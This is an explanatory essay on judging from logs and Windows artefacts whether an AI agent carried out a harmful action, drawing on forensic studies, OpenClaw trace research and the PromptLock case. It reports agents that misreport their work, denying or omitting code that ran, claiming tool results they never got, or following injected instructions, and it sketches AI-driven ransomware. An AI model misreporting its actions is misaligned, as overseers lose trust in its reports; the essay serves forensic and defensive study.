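# Evidence from logs on whether an AI system carried out a harmful action

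## What a log can show about an act

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a mail account, that let it act over many steps with little supervision. When people suspect an agent of doing harm, they usually start with logs, the records that software writes automatically as it runs. Investigators in digital forensics, the study of computers as evidence, have worked with such records for decades and have long worried that a record of one event is easily mistaken for a record of another. Agents add another difficulty because the suspected agent writes part of the evidence itself.

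Suppose a company's security staff find a script for breaking into a web server in a coding agent's working folder. The script is an artefact, a trace that some activity left on the system, and by itself it doesn't show whether the agent attacked anyone. An employee may have asked for the script to test the company's own server, or it may have arrived inside a code library that the agent downloaded. The agent may have written it and never run it, run it and got an error, or run it successfully against a practice machine. The agent may also have used it to break into somebody's server. The file would be the same in all of these cases. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, a lecture for forensics students, makes the general point that an examiner observes the results of an event and never the event itself.

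### Who writes the records

An agent at work leaves at least six kinds of record, with different authors. In the table, a run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish, and a tool call is the model's request for software to do something, such as run a command. The provider is the company that runs the model, the operator is the party that deploys the agent, and the user is the person who gives it tasks.

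| Record | What writes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript: instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, tool calls and results | The software around the model, partly from text the model composes | Events outside the agent's own tools; often most of the reasoning |
| Tool-call record | The software around the model | Whatever a command set in motion after it returned |
| Host log | The operating system of the agent's machine | Why a program ran, and for which run if several share an account |
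| Network log | Routers and firewalls | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Monitoring alert | A detection program of the provider or operator | Anything its rules do not match; whether the act succeeded |
| Affected party's log | The target's own server | Who or what was behind the address |

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left on disk by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and use through messaging apps. They performed a series of actions with it and compared the disk before and after each one. Every tool call left two entries in the transcript, both with the same identifier. The first holds the tool's name and arguments. The second holds the output and an error flag, and for shell commands sometimes an exit code and a duration. A separate runtime log records the start and end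 of each call under the same identifier, so an investigator can check the two records against each other. A call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. However, when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who arrives two days late may have only the transcript.

A transcript contains both tool calls, which the software records as they happen, and a closing report, in which the model tells the user what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two across 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, which contained 355,942 tool calls. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. Some of this omission is harmless, since a summary should be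 shorter than a log, and coverage was no lower in sessions that later needed a human to correct them. A bigger problem for an investigator is that the further the work departed from the agent's stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan.

Reasoning text is weaker evidence of what an agent was doing than it seems. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the providers of leading models return summaries of the reasoning along with an encrypted version, and that models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. OpenClaw also does not store the full context, meaning all the input the model had when it acted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on how to report security incidents that involve agents, raises the same problem for attacks, where manipulated context may exist only before or during the act.

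Monitoring alerts have a different weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a common design that learns a baseline of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as an odd sequence of tool calls or access to an unfamiliar resource. Such an alert is evidence that the behaviour was unusual, but harmless behaviour can also be unusual, for example on the first day of a new project.

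### From presence to direction

An investigator may want to make four claims of increasing strength. These are presence (the means of harm were there), call (the agent requested their use), execution (they ran) and effect (they changed something in the world). Two further claims concern who was behind the event. Attribution links it to a system, a run, an account or a person, and direction specifies whether a person told the agent to do the act or the agent chose it.

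A directory listing supports the claim that a harmful file was present. So does a scanner match between the file and known indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that suggest a break-in. Even this modest claim can be wrong, because security manuals and test suites quote attack code, and a scanner that searches for a string of text will match the quoted code as readily as a working attack.

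The natural evidence that an agent made a call is a tool-call entry whose arguments include the script's name and the target's address. That entry doesn't prove the call was carried out. OpenClaw, for example, has an approval step that can hold risky calls until a person authorises them. The agent's statement that it used a tool is much weaker evidence. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if its final answer asserts a tool's result but the step logs contain no tool output. A message such as "I ran the exploit and gained access" should be checked against the logs in the same way before anyone treats it as a confession.

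Showing that code ran requires a tool result with output and an exit code, or an entry in the operating system's record of processes. Windows also keeps traces that distinguish programs that ran from programs that were only on the disk, though not always clearly. An innocent explanation is that the script started but did nothing of interest. For example, it may have printed its help text and stopped with an exit code of zero.

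Code can also run without an explicit call to it. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, using sandbox tests without network access. They gave agents built on 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder containing one planted file, named after a module in Python's standard library. When Python starts in that folder, it searches there first, so a line meant to load the standard module loads the planted file instead. The file runs its own code (here, code that wrote a harmless marker file) and then loads the real module, so the task continues as normal. The planted file was present in all 90 trials, and its code ran in 62. In 45 of the trials, the file was named after a module that other libraries usually load in the background. Agents explicitly imported that module in only 8 of these trials, but the planted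 code ran in 39, so a search of the transcripts for such imports would have missed most of the cases. A search for the file's name would have returned many matches, but reading a file does not run it, and agents opened the file to read it in 40 of the 45 trials.

In 49 of the 62 trials where the code ran, the agent's closing report did not mention it. In three more, the agent denied there that the code had run, including one trial with 19 executions on record. The final state of the folder could also mislead. Agents deleted the marker file in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four, and in one trial where the planted code never ran, an agent happened to save its own report at the marker's path. None of this shows that the agents meant to hide anything, since ordinary tidying would look the same. Yang and colleagues could tell the cases apart because a file monitor outside the agent's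 environment recorded the full file history, which they matched to the times of the agent's commands. The trials show that a report can be wrong about whether code ran, but with three trials per model in each condition and one simple set of tools, the rates will not carry over to other settings.

To establish that an action had an effect, an investigator needs evidence from the place where the harm would have happened, usually the target's own log of a new account, a changed file or outgoing data. A result in the agent's transcript is not enough, even if it reports success. In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, the agent calls a tool named send_money and gets a result back, but no money moves because the bank is simulated. Someone who had only the transcript might not be able to tell that the transfer wasn't real.

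Investigators usually attribute an act by matching records. The target's log shows a request from a certain address at a certain second, and a run's tool-call record shows the same request at the same second. Shared addresses, stolen credentials and unsynchronized clocks can all produce a false match or hide a true one. For cases where nobody knows which agent was involved, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that the investigator plant randomly chosen marker strings in content the agent will read, note the time, and ask each model vendor to search a narrow window of its own logs for them. A vendor that finds matches gets a ranked list of candidates and can suspend the account or pass the result on for legal process. The method works only if the agent is still active and the vendors cooperate. It also identifies only an account, which several people may share or a thief may be using.

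Direction is the hardest of the six to establish from a log. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four classes: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those nobody can classify. An instruction that the transcript attributes to the user may have come from elsewhere. When OpenClaw's main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the order it writes appears in the subagent's transcript under the role "user". An agent may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document (prompt injection). *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that it is difficult to distinguish injection from the agent's own harmful mistakes afterwards without a trace of how the agent reached its decision.

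An experiment by Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, helps show how much such a trace has to contain. They took saved runs from the AgentDojo banking tasks and asked language models to act as the forensic examiner. In one run the agent reads a bill, then submits a transfer to the account number on it and cites "in-3" as its basis. The tool log shows what the agent submitted and what came back, but an examiner cannot establish what "in-3" refers to without the table that links each label to a record. When the table was withheld, Anthropic's model Sonnet still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that needed the table, and 22 of those answers agreed with the complete record. An examiner with only the partial record could not tell those 22 from the other four.

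Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a related fault when they had a model check agents' claims against the tool logs. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims judged unsupported in hand coding, and they drew no conclusions from that measure. Anyone who uses a language model to read a large transcript faces the same problem.

### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists had to separate claims of this sort long before AI agents existed. In 1998 Cook, Evett and colleagues, who had worked on the problem in the Forensic Science Service of England and Wales, set out a hierarchy of propositions that the field still uses. A source-level proposition is about where a trace came from: the blood is the defendant's. An activity-level proposition is about what someone did, such as whether the defendant hit the victim. An offence-level proposition is about whether that act was a crime. *Forensic trace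 DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* illustrates the gap between source and activity with a knife. Everyone agrees that the DNA on the handle is yours, but you may have stabbed the victim or only shaken hands with the person who did. The University of Dundee's teaching text *Activity level propositions* illustrates the gap between activity and offence with a defendant who kicked the claimant, possibly lawfully.

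The forensic levels of source, activity and offence fit agents roughly, but they are useful. "This agent wrote the script" is a source-level claim. Claims about call, execution and effect belong to the activity level, and "the agent, or its user, gained access without permission" is a claim about an offence. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) write in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* that the difference between activity and offence often lies in intent or consent, and that biological results have no bearing on either. A tool-call record can provide some evidence of both because it appears alongside the instructions, but it will not contain the email in which the server's owner agreed to a security test.

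Strong evidence at one level is not necessarily strong evidence at the next. The International Society for Forensic Genetics says it is highly misleading to apply a figure for whose DNA was found to the question of how it got there, and warns that this can lead to miscarriages of justice. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to match a script's fingerprint indisputably to the agent's own write command, and then treat it as equally certain that the agent carried out the attack.

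### How much a record should change one's mind

The usual way to express the weight of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the act happened than if it did not. It enters the odds form of Bayes' rule. Write *A* for the claim that the agent attacked the server and *E* for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

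The last fraction is the prior odds (the odds before considering the evidence), and the one before it is the likelihood ratio. Their product is the posterior odds. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that before anyone opened the folder, the probability that this agent had attacked this server was 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If it did attack, a script would very likely still be there, and we can set that probability at 0.95. If it did not, there might be a script anyway, because coding agents handle such material for legitimate reasons, and we can set that probability at 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Finding the script therefore raises the odds to about 3.2 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

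The script therefore triples the probability of an attack, but that probability is still tiny. It is a mistake to conclude that a script almost certainly means an attack because an attack would almost certainly leave a script. Forensic scientists call this mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. Hicks and colleagues show that it is still a mistake when the likelihood ratio is very large. With a likelihood ratio of one million and prior odds of one to ten million, the resulting probability is 9%.

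Now the server's owner produces a log with an entry that matches the script's request, at a time when the agent was running. If the attack happened, such an entry has probability 0.9, because logs are sometimes lost. If it did not, a matching entry would be a strange coincidence, with a probability of, say, 0.001. The ratio is 900. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply, as *A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains. The log entry then raises the odds of an attack from 3.2:99 to about 29:1, or from a probability of about 3% to about 97%.

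The tests by Yang and colleagues allow a version of this with real counts. The planted file was present in every trial, whether or not its code ran, so as evidence of execution it has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is worth nothing. Some file stood at the marker's path at the end of 56 of the 62 trials where the code ran, and in one of the 28 where it did not, for a ratio of about 25. (With a single trial in the denominator, this is a rough figure.)

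Two records are independent here if, once we know whether the attack happened, learning the first doesn't change the probability of the second. *Sensitivity of inferences in forensic genetics to assumptions about founding genes* (2009) states that multiplication fails for DNA markers when they all share some unobserved factor other than the one in question. With agents, the shared factor is often the agent itself. Suppose the "server log" is a file in the agent's own folder, where the agent saved what it described as the server's response. An agent that was rehearsing an attack, or making one up, would produce the script and the response together. The probability of the second record, given the first and no attack, might then be 0.45 instead of 0.001. The likelihood ratio for the second record would fall from 900 to 2, and the probability of an attack would end at about 6%.

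In these cases, corroboration therefore means support from a second record that the suspected system could not have written or altered. The C-Scale, which grades the strength of digital evidence, similarly treats evidence as stronger when several independent sources agree and are hard to tamper with, according to *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024). The paper recommends that examiners check, among other things, whether the user in question had permission to change the record and whether the machine had software that could do it. An agent that works with its user's full permissions can edit whatever the user can, so its report and a log in the user's home folder may amount to one source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,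 through its cybersecurity centre, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

A fair objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the numbers. Overill and Collie (2021), in *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations*, found that digital forensics, unlike older forensic disciplines, does not generally quantify its results, though they think it should. There is also dispute over who should supply the numbers. On the standard account, which Hicks and colleagues defend, the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the court supplies the prior odds. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, reply that Bayesian theory applies to a person's own decisions and does not justify one person giving a ratio to another, especially without stating how uncertain it is. The example supports their point about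 uncertainty. If the chance of a coincidental log entry is 0.01 rather than 0.001, the 97% drops to 74%. If the prior is instead one in ten thousand, the 97% drops to 22%. The comparison between the two records holds under these changes, and it may be the more useful result for an investigator deciding where to look next.

The probability required depends on the decision. Reasonable suspicion is a belief, based on specific facts, that something wrong may have happened, and it justifies investigating further. Proof on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, means the claim is more likely true than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, means no reasonable explanation other than guilt remains.

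On the invented figures, the script alone gives a 3% probability that the agent attacked the server. That may be enough to justify asking the server's owner for a log, but it is far below the balance of probabilities. The owner's log raises the probability to 97%, well above that standard. Courts generally decline to put a percentage on reasonable doubt, so there is no numerical threshold for deciding whether 97% would satisfy a criminal court. The 97% is also only the probability that the agent attacked the server, and does not cover whether anyone told it to.

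## Programs found on a computer and programs that ran

Long before AI agents existed, forensic examiners had to decide whether a script or program found on a computer had ever run. On a Windows machine, a system record often preserves the name of a suspicious program that someone has since deleted. To determine whether it ran, examiners commonly consult three artefacts: ShimCache, AmCache and Prefetch. Microsoft designed all three to help programs start quickly or keep working after an upgrade, so they don't always contain the information an investigator needs.

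### ShimCache

A program written for an old version of Windows may fail on a newer one. Windows can often make it work with a shim, a small piece of code that intercepts the program's requests to the system and adapts them. ShimCache is a list of files that Windows has checked to see whether they need a shim. In current versions, an entry gives the file's path and the time the file's contents last changed. *ShimCache and AmCache Forensic Analysis 2026* (Ray, 2025), a guide for investigators, notes that the entry does not include a run time, a run count, a user or command-line arguments.

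Windows keeps the list in memory and copies it to the registry, its database of settings, only when the machine shuts down or restarts. An examiner who copies the registry from a running server will therefore see no entries from the current session. *ShimCache (AppCompatCache) Internals* (2023), an analysis of the Windows code behind the list, adds that Windows can lose the new entries if the machine powers off abruptly, and that a program can run without leaving an entry.

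A program's entry in ShimCache does not by itself prove that the program ran. When someone opens a folder in File Explorer, Windows may add the programs in that folder to ShimCache, even if nobody runs them. The version of Windows determines whether an examiner can tell these entries from the ones created by a run. *Caching Out* (Parisi, 2015), an article for the security firm Mandiant, describes a flag that Windows versions from Vista to Server 2012 set when they start a program. Windows XP and Server 2003 have no such flag. Parisi thinks that every program listed on those two systems probably ran, partly for that reason and partly because no documentation mentions entries for files that did not run.

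For Windows 10 and later, the published advice conflicts. Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders* warns that ShimCache cannot prove a program ran on these versions. But the last four bytes of an entry sometimes hold the value 1, and Velociraptor's *Windows.Registry.AppCompatCache*, the documentation for a tool that collects such records, says this value indicates execution. Ray says the value makes a run highly likely but shouldn't serve as proof on its own. Nextron Systems' *SHIMcache*, part of the manual for a malware scanner, says without qualification that the cache tracks files "that were executed", and adds that the timestamp may be the date of the last run. Two examiners following different manuals could therefore reach different conclusions from the same entry. The value is a reasonable guide to which machines to examine first, but Microsoft's caution is the better policy when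 accusing somebody.

### A modification date mistaken for a run date

Parisi describes a real intrusion on a machine running Windows Server 2003. Its ShimCache held two entries for the attacker's program, which Parisi calls Malware.exe, dated 1 February 2003 and 15 September 2003. A reader who mistook these dates for run times would conclude that the attacker had been on the server since 2003, nine years before the actual break-in.

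The dates are modification times, however. A file can keep its modification time when someone copies it to another machine, and an intruder can set it to any value. To find out when the program reached this server, Parisi looked at the neighbouring entries. Directly below each Malware.exe entry was one for PSEXESVC.EXE, dated 8 October 2013 in one case and 11 October 2012 in the other. PsExec, a utility for starting programs on a remote machine, creates this file on the target machine when someone uses it, so here the modification date does show when PsExec ran.

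ShimCache places its newest entries at the top, so Windows must have added each Malware.exe entry after the PsExec entry beneath it. The order alone places the older Malware.exe entry only somewhere between the two PsExec dates, in 2012 and 2013. But the two files were next to each other both times, and PsExec is designed to start programs remotely, which supports dating the malware to both years. Parisi concluded that the malware was at least present on the server in 2012, and that the attacker had probably used PsExec to run it around both PsExec dates.

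ShimCache discards old entries to make room for new ones, and the 2012 entries were gone by the time Mandiant analysed the server. Parisi could use them only because the firm had collected a copy two months earlier.

### AmCache

AmCache comes from the same compatibility system and holds more detail. It records a file's path, size and publisher, and usually its SHA-1 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. For a large file, the hash covers only about the first 30 megabytes, so a search for it in a database of known malware can fail even when the database contains the file.

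The main published tests are in Lagny's *Analysis of the AmCache V2* (2019), written for the French national cybersecurity agency. Lagny installed and ran programs on virtual machines with successive versions of Windows and examined what each step added to the records. In one test on Windows 7, running the installer for Wireshark, a program that captures network traffic, added four paths to the record, but not the installer's own. When Lagny then started Wireshark for the first time, Windows added only the path of a helper program called dumpcap.exe. Programs that ran from a USB stick left no entry. One test program left an entry when it ran from a subfolder of the user's Documents folder, but not when it ran from Documents itself.

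On Windows 7, then, the record missed programs that had run. From Windows 8 on, it also included programs that had not, because Windows began to list every program file in an application's installation folder. Lagny found three kinds of entry in Windows 10 version 1709 and the two releases after it:

- programs with a graphical interface that ran and needed a shim;
- program and driver files that arrived as part of an installation;
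- program files in a folder that a scheduled Windows task scans, namely the two Program Files folders and the user's Desktop.

Only a program of the first kind is certain to have run. The scheduled task will list a hacking tool on the Desktop whether or not anybody opened it, so the entry is almost no evidence that the tool ran (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

The registry stores a last-write time for each entry, but this time is also hard to interpret because its meaning differed in nearly every version Lagny tested.

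| Windows version | What an AmCache entry's last-write time usually reflects |
|---|---|
| 8 | A run, an installation or the next scheduled inventory, depending on the type of program; for Windows' own programs, nothing Lagny could identify |
| 10, version 1507 | In most cases, the scheduled inventory |
| 10, version 1511 | The first run, or the installation of the application that the file belongs to |
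| 10, version 1607 | In the older part of the record, as in 1511; in the newer part, always a scheduled scan |
| 10, version 1709 and the next two releases | The first run, for graphical programs that ran and needed a shim; for others, a run or the first scan after the file appeared, whichever came earlier |

An examiner can't rely on the Windows version alone when using a table like this, because AmCache's behaviour depends on system libraries that Microsoft also updates on older machines. A fully updated Windows 7 computer may keep its AmCache in the Windows 10 format. Lagny cautions that the conclusions come from experiments, not from Microsoft's source code, and that the tests don't support any inference from a missing entry. The tests also stop at 2019, although Ray's guide, which its publisher reviewed for 2026, still refers readers to them for the differences between versions.

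*Forensic journey*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, shows how easily even specialists mistake a program's presence for evidence that someone used it. It warns that AmCache is "not a true execution log" and that two of the three kinds of entry confirm only that a file was there, but its summary table treats presence in the main list as meaning that a program likely ran. In one worked example, a suspected insider denies having run any suspicious program. AmCache has an entry for winscp.exe, a file-transfer program, in the person's Downloads folder, and Securelist infers that someone likely used it to transfer files before deleting it.

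The inference that the program ran can be defended. Lagny did not find Downloads among the folders that the scheduled task scans, so if the program did not arrive with an installation, the remaining explanation for its AmCache entry is that it ran. This reasoning holds only if the list of scanned folders is complete and Microsoft hasn't changed it since. AmCache does not record what a program did, so it doesn't support the claim that the program transferred files. To support that claim, the examiner would need network records or the logs of the server that received the files. In *Windows.Forensics.Amcache*, Velociraptor's documentation for this artefact, Chatelan and Malherbe tell users to corroborate execution with other artefacts.

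### Prefetch

Prefetch is much better evidence that a program ran. Windows records which files and folders a program uses in about the first ten seconds after it starts, so that it can load them faster next time. *Prefetch* (Hartman, 2023) explains that Windows creates a file for the program in a dedicated folder and updates that file on each later run. Browsing a folder doesn't create or update these files. Microsoft's incident responders describe Prefetch as generally reliable evidence of execution.

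Prefetch also gives a better record of when a program ran. On Windows 8 and later, a Prefetch file stores the program's last eight run times. The file's creation time, minus up to ten seconds for the monitoring period, gives the approximate time of the first run. This fails if someone deleted an earlier Prefetch file for the same program, because the next run creates a new file with a later date.

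Prefetch files are often missing where they would be most useful. Windows Server has Prefetch switched off by default, and servers are common targets. Windows also keeps only 1,024 of these files and discards the oldest. SANS's *What is New in Windows Application Execution*, an older article from a security training institute, reports that investigators at the firm CrowdStrike routinely met state-backed intruders who tried to delete Prefetch files, and that the popular cleaning program CCleaner removes them by default. If a machine has no Prefetch file for a program, the examiner must first check whether Prefetch was on and whether anything had deleted the file.

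When Prefetch is unavailable, Microsoft recommends SRUM, a Windows database of resource use that records which programs ran and which account ran each one. The account information helps with attribution, but the timestamps give only a rough period. Another artefact, UserAssist, contains a run count and a last-run time. On Windows 10 and later, both can change when a user right-clicks a program in the Start menu and opens its file location, even though this doesn't start the program. Microsoft advises investigators to rely instead on a separate field that records how long the program's window was in use, which this action doesn't change.

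A Prefetch record can show that a program ran, but even a perfect one does not show what the program achieved. Scripts are harder to trace, which matters for AI agents because they write so many. When an agent runs a Python script, Windows starts the Python interpreter, so the Prefetch file is for the interpreter. The script may appear in that file's list of files, but this does not prove that it ran, because the interpreter also opens files that it only reads as data.

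### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

To find out which programs an agent ran, an investigator may have to rely on the agent software's own files. For example, OpenClaw's recommended installation on Windows puts it inside a Linux environment, so most of the programs it starts are Linux programs, which Windows artefacts are unlikely to list. Gruber and Hilgert studied what investigators can learn from OpenClaw's own files.

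Gruber and Hilgert studied version 2026.2.2-3 of the agent on a virtual machine running Debian 13, a version of Linux. They first read the source code to find where the software might store data. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as installing the agent, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event, or having it start a subagent. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk. A program compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had been created, deleted, renamed or altered. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out changes from unrelated background activity, opened the remaining files and checked their contents against the actions they had taken.

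Nearly everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Its contents can be sorted by whether a program was only on the disk, had run, or had reached a step in between.

| Step | Where the trace is | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Skill installed | Skill folders; the list of skills saved with a session | Instructions for a type of task were available |
| Tool permitted | The main settings file; lists of tools in the runtime log | The model could have requested the tool |
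| Tool called | A tool-call entry in the transcript | The model requested the tool with these arguments |
| Result returned | The matching result entry; the call's end in the runtime log | The tool finished and returned this output or error |

In OpenClaw, a skill is a text file with instructions for the model on how to do something with its tools. Because a skill is only guidance, one with an alarming name is weaker evidence than an alarming program in AmCache. OpenClaw also comes with some skills, which the owner may never have looked at. The session record may preserve the text about skills that the software gave to the model, which would show that the model received the guidance but not that it followed it.

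An investigator needs to know what the agent was permitted to do at the time of the incident, but the settings file shows only its current permissions. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its settings, so Gruber and Hilgert suggest using the last backup from before the event. The runtime log, which is kept for only 24 hours, also contains lists of the tools available to the model. These lists are not labeled by session, so the investigator has to match them to sessions by time.

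OpenClaw's records of scheduled tasks are similar to the Windows records. One file lists the tasks and when they should run, and each task has a separate file that records when it ran and how each run ended. If a task to upload a folder every night appears only in the first file, an investigator knows the upload was planned but does not yet have evidence that OpenClaw ever carried it out.

When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds a suffix to the transcript's file name, but leaves the transcript on the disk. OpenClaw also keeps a list of subagents. Depending on the settings, it may remove a subagent from this list as soon as the subagent finishes, or about an hour after the subagent was created. An empty list is therefore poor evidence that the agent delegated nothing. The subagent's transcript often remains after its entry is removed.

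The transcript can also help investigators recover old versions of files. If the agent read or edited a document, the tool call and its result preserve text from that moment, which can help show what the document contained before a later change. The transcript does not record edits that the user made directly. This gap can matter a great deal for the agent's instruction and memory files, because a user could change what the agent believed without any tool call recording the change.

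These findings cover one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last. Other agent software may keep much less. They compared their results with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents, and that study recovered no structured record of tool calls. An investigator of such a system might have to infer actions from operating-system traces, with the same ambiguity as in the Windows examples.

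### Where an action came from

Once the investigator has established that the agent called a tool, they still need to find out what led it to do so. Gruber and Hilgert start at the tool call and work backwards through the transcript, where each entry includes the identifier of the previous one. The source may be a user's message, a note in the agent's memory, a scheduled task or the model's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then assigns the action to one of Gruber and Hilgert's four classes of origin.

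Suppose an agent deleted a company's backups. If the user had written "delete last year's backups", the action was directly instructed. If the user had written "free up some disk space" and the agent chose the backups, it derived the action from an ambiguous instruction. If nobody had mentioned storage and the agent deleted them while preparing a sales report, the agent started the action itself. The fourth class, indeterminate, is for cases where the surviving records aren't enough to tell which of these happened, for example because OpenClaw had replaced the relevant part of a long conversation with a summary before the model acted.

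Gruber and Hilgert treat the classes as points on a spectrum and call this stage interpretive because it produces no new traces. Whether an instruction counts as ambiguous depends on how the examiner reads the user's words. Two examiners reading the same transcript might disagree about whether "clear out the old files" covers backups, and Gruber and Hilgert did not test how often examiners would agree.

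The classes can also mislead when a task was scheduled. Gruber and Hilgert count a scheduled action with no user message just before it as an indicator of autonomy, but the user may have asked for the task weeks earlier in a different session. An investigator should find out who created the task, and in response to what, before deciding that the agent acted on its own initiative. An investigator should also check the origin of any memory note that prompted the action, since the agent may have written it because the user said "remember this". Disputes over who is answerable for the action start from this classification but involve more than the log.

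### Why running the agent again may not help

An investigator could try to resolve an indeterminate case by giving the same agent the same request and observing what it does. Lagny used repetition to learn what an AmCache entry means, but with agents it works only for some traces. Gruber and Hilgert found that the configuration files, the folder layout and the pattern of file creation stayed the same across their runs. Although they had fixed everything they could control, the model's reasoning, its sequence of tool choices and the notes it wrote to memory varied. For example, a request for a reminder sometimes led the agent to create a scheduled task and sometimes to edit a file of things to check periodically. An investigator who looked in only one of these places could miss the trace.

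Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons the agent may act differently from one run to the next. The model's output involves random sampling, so the same input can produce different outputs. The input may also differ, because OpenClaw assembles it each time from memory and workspace files that change. Finally, outside services may return different answers over time. An investigator could remove the second cause only with a copy of the full context, which OpenClaw does not save. Gruber and Hilgert note that even restoring every input would not guarantee a unique explanation for what the agent did.

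A rerun in which the agent behaves well is weak evidence of what it did in the original run. Suppose an agent deletes the backups one time in twenty in a given situation. If an investigator recreates the situation perfectly and runs it twenty times, the chance of seeing no deletion is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A rerun in which the agent does delete the backups shows that the model can make that choice in similar circumstances, which is useful for preventing another incident. To show that the agent deleted them in the original run, the investigator still needs the original tool call, its result, and a record from the storage system that the backups disappeared at that time.

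## Two announcements of AI-run attacks: PromptLock and the Anthropic espionage report

Outsiders usually learn about an AI-run attack from a company's announcement and have to judge it without most of the underlying records. In August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used a language model. ESET had the program but no sign that anyone had used it against a victim. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had its own logs of the activity but published no indicators of compromise that others could use to look for the same attacks.

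### The PromptLock samples

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals files so that an attacker can demand payment. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* dates the discovery to 25 August, while Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) dates it to the morning of the announcement, 26 August. ESET named the program PromptLock and knew nothing about its origin except that somebody in the United States had uploaded it.

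PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model instead of most of the usual attack code. It sent these instructions to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, then executed the scripts the model wrote in reply. According to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), these scripts could list the files on a machine, inspect them, send some to the attacker and encrypt them. A function for destroying files seemed unfinished. ESET published the fingerprints of seven samples, four for Linux and three for Windows.

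ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that the program was probably a proof of concept (a demonstration that something is possible) or a work in progress. Cherepanov told CyberScoop that ESET had seen no deployment in its telemetry, the data its security products send back. This was limited evidence, because the telemetry covers only machines with those products and, according to one of the program's authors, no major antivirus vendor detected the file at the time.

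A better clue was the ransom's Bitcoin address in the samples. It appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's anonymous creator, so an attacker who used it could not have collected any money. Such an address is more likely to appear in a demonstration than in finished ransomware, though a criminal might have used it as a placeholder.

In its press release, ESET (2025) was more dramatic, calling the threat "very real" and saying that PromptLock decides autonomously whether to steal or encrypt data, although it too called the program a proof of concept. ESET's main claim was that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. That is a claim that the program existed, but readers could easily take it to mean that someone had used it in an attack.

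### How the story changed in the press

CyberScoop's first report opened with ESET's claim to have identified AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", which usually means that malware is circulating outside a laboratory. Later in the article, ESET said the sample was probably not "fully operational malware deployed in the wild". Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had the subheading "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models". ESET had no evidence that criminals had written the program or that anyone had used it.

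Researchers at New York University had created PromptLock. Md Raz, a doctoral student who led the work, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. The team had not clearly marked the upload as academic, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

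ESET updated its post on 3 September to say that academic researchers had contacted it and that the prototype from their study closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned this two days after its announcement, which would be about 28 August. Either ESET took several days to update the post or the university's account is imprecise. ESET still claimed to have found the first known AI-powered ransomware, and said the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept.

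Some of the corrections overstated what ESET had claimed. iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware developed by malicious actors, and Tom's Hardware wrote in *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* that ESET had announced ransomware in the wild. In fact, ESET had left authorship open and had doubted from the start that anyone was using the program. Someone who read only these corrections would think that ESET had retracted a claim about an attack.

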